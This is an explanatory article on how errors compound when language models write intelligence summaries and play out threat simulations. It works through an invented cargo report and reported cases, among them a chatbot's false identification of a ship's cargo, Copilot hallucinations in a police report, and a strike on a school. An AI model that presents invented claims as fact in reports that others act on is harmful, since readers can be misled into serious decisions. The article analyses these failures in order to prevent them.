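# Error compounding in AI-generated intelligence summaries and threat simulations

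## What AI-written intelligence summaries and threat simulations are

An intelligence summary condenses reports from one or more sources for analysts or decision-makers. A threat simulation plays out a scenario over several turns to explore how an adversary might behave or a crisis might develop. Governments and armed forces have produced both for decades, with people doing the reading, writing and role-play. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now do a growing share of this work.

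AI-written summaries and simulated moves usually become input for later work. A summary goes into a longer report, which then goes into a briefing. In a simulation, each move becomes the situation that the next player has to respond to. A small mistake can therefore be passed on. Error compounding means that an early error makes later outputs wrong, or more wrong, because they build on it.

### One report, from the dock to the decision

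*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe, and do much of the interpreting, where they cannot. An invented report shows how many parties this involves.

Suppose a dock worker at Port Ansel tells a case officer that on 3 May the freighter *Corvina* loaded 40 crates labelled "pump parts". The worker did not see inside any crate, and heard from a colleague that the ship was going to Tarsk. The case officer writes this up, which completes the collection stage. A desk officer with two hundred other reports to read shortens it to a sentence or two. Someone else combines that summary with an intercepted call, in which a shipping agent in Tarsk asks for a heavy crane, and a public register that shows a change of owner in April. Intelligence services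 call this step "fusion". An analyst then judges what the evidence means, perhaps that the cargo is probably equipment for Tarsk's refinery. A briefer condenses the analyst's two pages into a half-minute briefing for a naval commander, who decides whether to send a patrol boat.

A language model may now work at every stage between the dock worker's observation and the commander's order. It can translate the notes, summarise them and draft the report. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot, using a model from 2023, summarised a handbook and a mission report well. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built an agent for spot reports, which are short accounts of something that has just happened, and the task force's lead said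 it cut the work from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

Agencies have also begun to use AI for work that requires judgement. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA has used AI to produce its first intelligence report with no human involvement. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. These assistants are meant to help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people keep the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. If the same kind of tool both drafts and verifies, whatever misleads it in drafting may also mislead it in verifying.

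Each handover also loses information, with or without AI. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, in The Cipher Brief, points out that the finished document mostly omits the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed. Someone who reads the briefing on the *Corvina* learns about the refinery but not about the analyst's doubts. Some in the CIA would like to abandon the sequence altogether. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes a model in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. That would be faster, but it would probably also remove some of the pauses in which a person rereads what came before.

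### How a model writes a summary

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. To summarise the dock worker's report, it takes in the instruction and the report, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Later training makes the results more useful and more accurate, but the procedure stays the same. The wording of the summary depends on patterns in the training text as well as on the report, and in that text a freighter, some crates and a vague label may well appear near the word "missile". Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a wrong word early in a sentence leads the model to write the rest of the sentence to fit it.

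Most systems also pick tokens with some randomness. Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day and got a different list of documents worth summarising, for no apparent reason. Nothing compares the finished sentence with the report it came from unless someone adds a step to do so. A validation layer is a check of this kind that sits between an AI output and its next use and can correct, hold or reject the output.

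With retrieval, the system first searches a store of documents, or the web, for passages relevant to the question, then adds them to the model's input and asks for an answer based on them. An analyst who asks where the *Corvina* is going gets an answer drawn from this week's reports instead of last year's training data, often with links. The US Department of War, the name the Defense Department has used since September 2025, promotes retrieval and Google Search on its staff platform GenAI.mil as something that "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". It is reasonable to expect some improvement, but the search can miss the report that matters or fetch one that a later report corrected, and the model still writes its answer token by token.

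### Kinds of error

Suppose the dock worker miscounted, and the *Corvina* actually took on 44 crates that did hold pump parts. A model's summary of the dock worker's report could go wrong in several ways.

| Line in the summary | Does the report support it? | Is it true? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The *Corvina* loaded 40 crates." | Yes | No | Factual error |
| "The *Corvina*, which has a new owner, loaded crates." | No | Yes | Faithfulness error |
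| "The crates hold missile parts." | No | No | Both |
| No mention that the worker never saw inside a crate | – | – | Omission |

A faithfulness error is a statement that the model's source material does not support, whether or not it is true, while a factual error is a false statement, which may itself come from a source. A reader can quickly find the new owner and the missile parts by checking the summary against the dock worker's report, but needs a second source, such as the port's own loading record, to find the miscount. Omissions are harder to notice because every sentence that remains checks out. Leaving out that the worker saw only labels is arguably worse than the miscount, since readers who don't know this will assume the labels match the contents.

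"Hallucination" is the loosest of these terms. It means content that a language model states as fact but that is unsupported, either by the material the model was given or by anything in the world. The missile parts are a hallucination in both senses, but the new owner is one only in the first, because the public register would confirm it. A buyer can therefore learn little from a published "hallucination rate" without knowing which sense the testers used.

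A file can also contain many errors that don't compound. One summary has the wrong date, a translation of the intercepted call has the wrong tonnage for the crane, and the register has a misspelt name. None of these errors made another more likely, and correcting one would not correct the others.

When "missile parts" is copied from the summary into the merged report, and from there into the briefing, three documents contain the same error. A reader who sees the claim in all three may well count three confirmations. This is a mild form of compounding, because the first document's error makes the later ones wrong, but no more wrong than the first.

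The error gets worse when a person or model reasons from the claim. If the crates hold missile parts, then the heavy crane in Tarsk is there to unload missiles, the April sale looks like an attempt to hide the owner, and the crew may be armed. These inferences are all sensible given the premise, but false. Deleting "missile parts" from the original summary does not remove these inferences, because they now appear in later documents as separate findings. They even seem to support the original claim, since missile parts would explain both the crane and the sale.

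Fluent writing makes this easier to miss. Generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and analysts who share their work may pass on an illusion of understanding, according to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

### How a model plays a country

A model that plays a president or a commander does the same thing as a model that summarises, but with different input. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system built at IQT Labs, part of the CIA-backed venture firm In-Q-Tel. Its public code makes it a convenient example.

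Each player in Snow Globe is a language model that receives the history of the game so far, a persona (a written description of whom it is playing) and a question, by default what action it takes in response. In a team, every member answers and a designated leader, also a model, combines the answers. Another model, the referee, turns the players' plans into a plausible story of what happens over the next month or year. It is instructed to include unexpected consequences, so riots and accidents can occur without any leader ordering them. That story goes into the history, and the next turn starts from there. Designers can also give each side its own incomplete history, so that one country does not know what the other has seen.

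The outcome of a simulation depends a good deal on the personas its leaders are given. Hogan and Brennen invented two countries in dispute over a province, gave each leader either a "dove" or a "hawk" persona, and ran each pairing 20 times for a single one-year move. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, 4 times when one side was a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw frequencies. The hawk personas also contain the words "even if it requires starting a war", so the result mainly shows that the models followed their instructions. The persona is the designer's guess at how an actual hawkish leader would behave, and the simulation doesn't test that guess.

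Unlike a summary, a simulation needs some invention, because a referee that never made anything up could not run the game. Hogan and Brennen call the creativity it needs "hallucination by another name", and *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about the CIA's own experiments with the software. This seems right up to a point, since a riot that no one planned is not an error in a simulation. But when Hogan and Brennen's referee did badly, it often attributed plans to players who had never stated them. Such a plan enters the game's history like any other event, and every later move can build on it. An invented event can also be mistaken for a real one if someone quotes it in a report and a reader assumes that a source observed it.

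People who use these systems may not notice their errors. In an April 2025 game at In-Q-Tel, six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants that mixed the fictional scenario with real-world facts. Everyone who answered the survey afterwards agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Brennan and colleagues found in the chat logs that only one player had asked the assistant for its sources, and that player had far more experience writing prompts than the others.

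### The standards a report has to meet

American intelligence analysts have had written rules for much of this since long before chatbots. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) recounts how Congress passed a reform law after a 2002 estimate got Iraq's weapons programmes wrong, and how that law led to common standards for analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's spy agencies, sets out these standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Its director approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Four of the directive's nine "tradecraft" standards matter most for error compounding.

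Analysts should identify the sources behind a judgement and describe what affects their quality, such as access, motivation, possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. For the *Corvina*, that means telling the reader that the source is a dock worker who read labels and learned the destination second-hand.

Analysts should state how likely an event is, using the directive's fixed vocabulary, and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They should also explain where the uncertainty comes from and how far the judgement depends on assumptions.

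The directive's standard on assumptions is probably its closest thing to a defence against compounding errors. It distinguishes underlying information from assumptions, which are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and from judgements, which are conclusions drawn from both. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills a gap in the information, the analyst should state it and explain how the judgement would change if the assumption is wrong. If the analyst writes "we assume the labels are accurate", a reader who later learns they are not knows which conclusions to withdraw.

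Under the last of the four, a report should include alternative plausible hypotheses and the signs that would make them more or less likely. Simulations fit here because the directive's definition includes exploring near-term outcomes and imagining possible futures. A simulated move is still not intelligence information, so a report that uses one should keep it with the assumptions and hypotheses.

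McMahon, an intelligence analyst in the US government, worked out what an AI tool would need to do to meet the last two. In one example, surveillance officers watch a suspected spy run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should report those acts, then state separately, with a citation, that they may indicate counter-surveillance. A summary that describes the driving only as "evasive" presents a judgement as a fact. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise everything that depended on the suspect being there.

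Directive 203 does not explicitly address technology in analysis, McMahon notes, and he wants it updated to make clear that the human analyst remains responsible. A separate intelligence community standard now covers how reports should cite open-source and commercial data, including AI-backed services, according to ExecutiveGov. These standards help police forces less, because Directive 203 does not apply to purely law enforcement information.

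### Who uses these tools in late 2026

The Pentagon is the largest known user. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum of 9 January, sets out seven lead projects intended to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. Agent Network is meant to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the strike, and Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. GenAI.mil is meant to give three million staff access to commercial models at all classification levels.

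Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the memorandum, under the heading "speed wins", that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". New models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and a monthly board can waive requirements that are not in statute. The department must also clear "blockers" from a list of areas that includes test and evaluation. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, as well as benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, but he did not order an error rate for the reports the models produce.

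GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 and passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By June the Department of War (2026) counted over 1.6 million users, who had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the newest figure, from September. These totals include everyone who uses the platform for any purpose, and the tools available at launch were cleared only for sensitive unclassified material, so the totals are a poor measure of how much intelligence work AI does. Staff can choose between Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to get "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Those opinions may not be independent,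 because the models probably share much of their training text.

Less is public about other users. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that ODNI is drafting a framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools across the spy agencies. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force worked with personnel from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military to build its spot-report agent for the White House task force on the football World Cup. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled war game, held in Norway in November 2025 to test whether mixed teams of people and AI are viable. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) covers an Arctic game that tested whether AI could play the adversary, a job that normally takes scarce and expensive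 human experts.

All these users work under different orders and safety rules. The United States has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce, according to experts cited by CNN and quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship set American forces in motion that spring.

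## Tracing a false claim from an AI's output to a decision

When a decision turns out to rest on a false claim, an investigator has to follow the claim back through each document and conversation that contained it, to find out where the error began and who could have caught it. The final briefing is a poor place to look for the cause because it presents the claim in its last and usually most confident form.

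At each handover, the investigator records the exact words of the claim, what the evidence available at that moment supported, what changed since the previous version, and who could have checked. Suppose the commander in the *Corvina* example has sent a patrol boat because the briefing mentioned missile parts. The merged report and the desk officer's summary contain the same words. The case officer's notes mention only crates labelled "pump parts" and that the dock worker did not see inside any of them. So the error entered between the notes and the summary. The desk officer had both texts and could have caught it in a minute, whereas the briefer would have had to ask for notes from several handovers earlier.

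A trace needs the exact wording of the claim at each step because the error is often a single changed word, such as "labelled" becoming "containing". It also needs dates, because a claim first written down after a decision can't have caused it, although it may have helped people defend it. Saying that someone "could have checked" means only that they had the evidence, or could get it, and had time to look. It doesn't settle whether they are to blame. Where the record has a gap, the right entry is "not known", because a plausible guess would add another unsupported claim.

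After finding where the error entered, the investigator works forwards again to find what people concluded from it. For the *Corvina*, that means withdrawing the suspicions about the crane and the change of owner as well as the missile parts.

Tracing a false claim depends on provenance, the record of where the claim came from and what happened to it afterwards. For an AI-assisted report, a useful record would include the question the analyst typed, the documents the system retrieved and the answer it gave. Neither of the two best-known cases has a public record that complete.

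### The report on the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials determined that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays CNN's story of 18 September. Hindustan Times, also relaying CNN, gives the steps in between, which the table lists by handover.

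| Step | Claim | Evidence for it | What changed | Who could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, produces reporting on the ship's manifest | Not public | Not public | – | Not known |
| An analyst asks a chatbot about that reporting, and the chatbot combines open sources with secret signals intelligence | The cargo is for a nuclear weapons programme | None that held up later | A false identification of the cargo appears | The analyst, by rereading the manifest reporting |
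| The analyst uses AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report | The same | Apparently nothing new | The format | The analyst, or a reviewer if there was one |
| The report circulates, and the military plans to intercept the ship | The same, now as grounds for boarding | The same | People begin to act on the claim | Any recipient who asked for the underlying reporting |
| Officials look more closely just before the operation | The chatbot got the cargo wrong | Not public | The military stands down | – |

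The false identification appeared at the second step, where the chatbot combined signals intelligence (intercepted communications) with publicly available material. This probably made the conclusion more convincing than it deserved to be. A reader who sees that a report draws on secret intercepts may well assume that they support its main claim, when they might only show where the ship was.

CNN's sources blame the chatbot for the misidentification, but without the manifest, the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer, outsiders can't tell what kind of error occurred. The chatbot may have misread the manifest, attached an intercept about other cargo to this ship, or assigned the material a use that none of its sources mentioned, and each of these errors would need a different remedy.

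The analyst then used AI a second time. As far as the public accounts show, this added no evidence, but it changed how the claim looked. As Ynet points out, the claim was now in the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Someone given a chatbot's answer at least knows to be wary of it, but officials seem to have learned that AI had helped write this report only when they examined it closely, so it probably carried no prominent label. A first-page note that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have taken almost no effort to add, and each recipient would have known what to check.

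The late check worked, but it is weak evidence that the system works, because the reason officials looked again is not in the published accounts. Every planned boarding may trigger a review of the underlying intelligence, in which case the safeguard worked as intended, with little time to spare. But if the check happened only because one officer had doubts, the next false report might get through.

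#### How far to trust the account

CNN's story relies entirely on unnamed sources, and the number of sources varies by detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the relevant passages. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two, including one of those sources, said that military planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The plan is therefore better supported than the claim about how close the two countries came to fighting, which is one person's judgement.

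CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. The Pentagon later sent a statement, which appears in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that neither confirms nor denies the episode. In it, an official declined to comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and said the department "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

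The outlets cited here all took the ship story from CNN, so dozens of articles about it should not make anyone more confident that it is true. The three *Corvina* documents have the same problem, since they all repeat one summary. Some retellings also changed details. In CNN's text, one person supplied both the "entirely false" and the "almost started a war" quotations, but The Indian Express attributes them to two different sources, which makes the account look better supported. It also says the analyst fed signals intelligence into the chatbot, while other outlets say the chatbot did the combining, and it credits "more experienced analysts" with a discovery that CNN attributes only to "officials". These changes leave the gist intact, but the discrepancy over the chatbot's role affects whether the analyst or the software chose the evidence, which an investigator would want to know.

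According to Ynet, one of CNN's sources said there had been other AI hallucinations of this kind. Veteran intelligence officials also told CNN that the tools increase pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust them, a form of automation bias. These are impressions not backed by a count.

An official inquiry could fill in most of the table's blanks. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to examine the incident. Their letter cites "a public report", so it is not independent confirmation either.

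### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its own supporters. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that gives safety advice on large events, had recommended that they get no tickets, mainly because of what West Midlands Police told it. The force had real grounds for concern, because in early September it received high-confidence intelligence of local tension and calls to protest. It also learned that some people in Birmingham had urged others to "arm themselves". At first the police still planned for the fans to come, but their assessment of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 tipped them towards a ban. Much of what they went on to write about that disorder was wrong.

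Two inquiries make this case far easier to trace than the one about the ship. Chief Inspector of Constabulary Andy Cooke's letter to the Home Secretary of 14 January, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), draws on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the advisory group's meetings. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, also drew on confidential material from the force for *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published on 22 February. In the table, the "gold" commander is in charge of strategy for an event, the "silver" commander is in charge of tactics, and "bronze" commanders each run one part of the operation.

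| Date | What happened | What the evidence supported | What changed, or who could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | An officer speaks to Dutch police commanders by video | Uncertain, because nobody recorded the call and accounts of it vary | The officer turns handwritten notes into an email and disposes of the notes |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group orally | Mostly what the commander told the group (Cooke) | A colleague gives a wrong number of burned Palestinian flags |
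| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a "slightly more clear rationale" for having no away fans | – | The police have to strengthen their case |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies by letter, with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam | Official Dutch accounts contradict several of them | Some of the letter's material came from an AI search (Home Affairs Committee) |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises giving Maccabi's fans no tickets | The briefing did not repeat the letter's errors | The group could have compared the police account with public Dutch reports |
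| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a written police report | The report contains at least eight inaccuracies, among them a match against West Ham that never took place | The intelligence bronze commander had no part in preparing it |
| 6 November | The match takes place without away fans | – | – |

The committee dates the written report to 23 October, probably because the police submitted it the day before the meeting.

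#### What the AI errors could have caused

The West Ham match, the most famous error in the case, cannot have caused the advice of 16 October. It appeared eight days later, in a document the police wrote to justify advice the group had already given. Accounts of the affair often get this order wrong. LBC's *Former West Midlands Police chief facing gross misconduct probe*, for instance, describes the ban as following safety concerns based on the inaccurate report. The report could still have mattered on 24 October, since the group's chair called that meeting "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stood.

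The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Microsoft Copilot. It also found that the letter of 10 October already contained material from an AI search. The letter therefore presented the advisory group's chair with AI-generated or AI-retrieved claims six days before the ban.

The letter's false claims may or may not have influenced the advice. The recordings show that the police did not repeat them aloud on 16 October, but Cooke assumed that the gold and silver commanders had them in mind when they chose what to recommend. That inference is reasonable, but no document can settle what the commanders were thinking. The police had other reasons to worry about the match, and on 8 October they had already suggested that the group review whether away fans should attend. They might well have recommended a ban even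 without Copilot's output.

The chair's successive requests probably made the problem worse. When the chair asked for a clearer rationale, the police sent the letter of 10 October. When the chair asked for the information behind the risk assessment, they sent the report of 24 October, which contained much more detail and more false statements. The committee concluded that the group had let the police "further harden their evidence". Asking for a stronger case without asking to see the sources is likely to produce a stronger case, but it doesn't check whether the claims are true.

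#### Following one sentence

The claim about people thrown into the water changed greatly in a few handovers. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Official Dutch reports, which West Midlands Police had reviewed, agree. In the letter of 10 October, this became "people were thrown into the river". One person was now several, and the quoted words don't identify the attackers or the victims. By 24 October the roles had reversed, and the claim was that Maccabi fans were "throwing innocent members of the public into the river".

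The wording of 10 October is arguably the more dangerous of the two, although it is vaguer. A reader could still have corrected "people were thrown into the river" by asking who threw whom. The later version answers that question, so readers are no longer prompted to ask it. The public record shows that the force had the correct version in its own files and could have compared the two sentences with it. The record does not show whether Copilot produced either sentence, or whether an officer filled in the missing attacker from memory or assumption.

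#### Copilot's errors and the police's own

Only one of the eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists, the claimed match against West Ham, has a publicly confirmed AI origin. An interviewee from the force told the inspectors that a Copilot search had produced it and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee describes the false claims about the fans' behaviour in Amsterdam as "partly AI-generated", but the evidence is confidential and the committee does not say which ones came from AI.

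At least one other error appears to be human. The report of 24 October gave the number of Dutch officers deployed for the match in Amsterdam as 5,000. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. They said they had mentioned 5,000 to West Midlands Police, but as their understanding of a deployment in Paris for an Israeli national team match. The force's record of the conversation gave a figure of about 2,000. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption". Confusion between Amsterdam and Paris in an unrecorded call would explain the figure at least as well.

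Several of the remaining statements exaggerate real incidents. The police wrote of "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers", but the official Dutch reports refer to a single reported assault on one driver. The police also wrote that several Dutch officers were injured, but the Dutch police knew of only one, who had lost some hearing. The letter of 10 October described fans "setting fire to Palestinian flags", based on one report that one person tried to burn one flag. The Dutch evidence includes fans targeting Muslims and pro-Palestinians as individuals, but the police report described 500 to 600 fans targeting "Muslim communities". A person who half-remembers a report can exaggerate it in this way, and so can a language model that summarises it. Without the Copilot prompts and answers, it is hard to tell from the wording which of them did.

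The police also compounded an error without AI, as far as is known. Over eight weeks, a warning against the ban became a claim of support for it in their accounts. Before the ban they had consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity. Its representative cautioned that he did not speak for the local community and, according to the force's own record, predicted that a ban "would not go down well". On 7 October officers told the advisory group that "Jewish community groups" were among those that had raised concerns about the match. The report of 24 October repeated the point in stronger terms. On 1 December an assistant chief constable told MPs that local Jewish people had been consulted and favoured the ban. He later apologised, saying he had misspoken while answering a question with several parts, and the Home Affairs Committee found no evidence that he meant to mislead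 it.

Every inaccuracy about Amsterdam on Cooke's list made the disorder look worse or the fans more dangerous. If the errors were unrelated, some would probably have understated the disorder or the danger. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, affected both the content and the strength of the force's assessments, and the committee agreed. Neither Cooke nor the committee found evidence that antisemitism played a part, but the committee could not rule out political pressure.

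Confirmation bias and AI error can both contribute to the same mistake. Bias helps explain why nobody removed a false statement, but it does little to explain who first produced it. Together they may be worse than either alone, because a search tool can supply a long list of plausible claims, and a reader who already expects the worst will tend to keep the ones that fit. Banning Copilot would have prevented the false claim about a West Ham match, but it would not have stopped officers from exaggerating what the Dutch reports contained.

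#### Who could have stopped it

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but Cooke found that some of the material in the 24 October report had not passed through it. This is perhaps the clearest missed check in the case. The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and the people best placed to give that assurance did not see the whole report. Anyone there who looked for a date, a score or a ticket for the West Ham match would have found none.

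People outside the force also had chances to catch the errors. The events in Amsterdam were on the public record, and the Home Affairs Committee thought the advisory group should have done some critical appraisal of its own. On 1 December the elected Police and Crime Commissioner, Simon Foster, quoted at length to MPs from an official Dutch report that contradicted the force's account. Yet at the same hearing he said he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing.

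Even the origin of the West Ham error took eleven weeks to establish. On 1 December Guildford told MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he attributed it to a Google search and said the force did not use AI. On 12 January he wrote to correct this and apologised. The committee accepted that nobody had initially told him about the use of Copilot, which it found was unauthorised. It also found that others in the force knew by the second hearing, and criticised his "lack of professional curiosity". A note beside the claim giving the tool, the query and the date would have shown its origin in minutes.

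Guildford retired in January, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) opened an investigation the same month. On 26 August 2026, having examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. According to LBC, Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member face allegations of potential gross misconduct, and the other two officers face allegations of potential misconduct. The allegation against Guildford is that he failed to ensure due diligence over the report. The IOPC has made no finding of wrongdoing and will decide whether anyone has a case to answer only when the investigation ends.

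### A correct note that never reached the target list

In Birmingham, and apparently in the case of the ship, people passed on something false, but mistakes can also happen when information fails to arrive. In late February 2026 an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the mistake to a building that the military had once classified as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool not linked to the official target database. The military reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

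An investigator who only traced the false claim backwards would find the old classification and might stop there, because the analyst's note was never part of the chain. So a trace also has to cover what other records existed at the time and why they didn't reach the decision-makers. In this case, part of the reason was that the target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

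How much AI contributed to the school strike is disputed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who deny that AI caused the mistake. Military Times cites a CNN report in which sources briefed on preliminary findings said Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. None of these accounts establishes whether the software proposed the school as a target.

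Even if it did, the software may have reproduced the database correctly. Its output would then contain a factual error but be faithful to its source, and only newer information, such as a recent image or the 2019 note, would have exposed the error. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that in late October two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the strike among examples of AI misuse while still asking whether it was based on a chatbot's advice.

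## Estimating how errors build up across steps and between AI agents

Tracing an error explains a single false claim after it has caused harm. People setting up the work or deciding whether to rely on it want to know beforehand how often errors are likely to occur and how far they will spread. No formula predicts this reliably yet, but simple ones show which factors matter.

### Treating every claim as a separate risk

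If each claim in a report is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then all n claims are correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With 40 claims and a 1% error rate, that probability is 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%, so about one such report in three contains at least one mistake.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no errors falls to s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − e). With a 1% error rate, the chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and with a 0.1% error rate, after about 693. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows a chain about ten times as long, although the gain looks small on a test of single questions.

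The same formula is behind a well-known argument that language models must fail at long texts, because they write one token at a time and each token might be wrong. With a 1% error rate per token, a passage of 100 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point out that models write many coherent pages and often correct themselves. They conclude that the formula gives the wrong curve for how accuracy changes with length, mainly because it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token.

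Dependence between errors changes how they are distributed across reports but not their average number, which is 40 × 1% = 0.4 per report either way. In an extreme case, a model misreads its source in one report out of a hundred, gets all 40 claims in that report wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Each claim still has a 1% error rate, but 99% of reports are perfect. Error compounding pushes real reports in this direction. Once "missile parts" is in the *Corvina* file, the claims about the crane, the sale and the crew tend to go wrong together. So if the 1% comes from counting errors in finished reports, the formula probably understates how many reports are perfect, and it doesn't show how bad the others can be.

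### A few claims carry most of the risk

Arbuzov and colleagues replace the single error rate with two. They cite measurements suggesting that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. Most other tokens follow from grammar or from what the text has just established, so a model rarely gets them wrong. If k of the n tokens are "key", the chance that everything is correct is roughly

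(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The model is about tokens, but it is easy to apply to claims. Suppose 4 of a report's 40 claims are key claims with an error rate of 5% each, and the other 36 have an error rate of 0.1% each. The chance that the report has no errors is 0.95⁴ × 0.999³⁶ ≈ 79%.

That is higher than 67%, but only because these rates imply fewer errors overall. The average error rate is now about 0.6%, and the one-rate formula also gives 79% at that rate. The two-rate model is more useful for deciding what to check. If a reviewer finds and fixes every error in the 4 key claims, the report's chance of being entirely correct rises to 96%. Fixing every error in the other 36 claims instead raises it only to 81%.

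The two models also give different results for long reports. If a report doubles to 80 claims but still has only 4 key ones, the two-rate model gives 75%, whereas the original formula with a 1% error rate gives 45%. Arbuzov and colleagues suspect that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text and may even stop growing. This seems plausible for a long report on one ship, but less so for a daily digest of forty unrelated events, where each event adds its own key claim.

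The two-rate model combines other people's findings, and nobody has fitted it to data. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that no one has measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, it allows for unequal risks but not for an error in one key claim making an error in another more likely. A reviewer also has to decide which claims are key before knowing which are wrong. A reasonable test is whether the report's conclusion would change if the claim were false.

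### Models that make more mistakes after seeing their own

Both formulas assume that a model is as reliable at the end of a job as at the start. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

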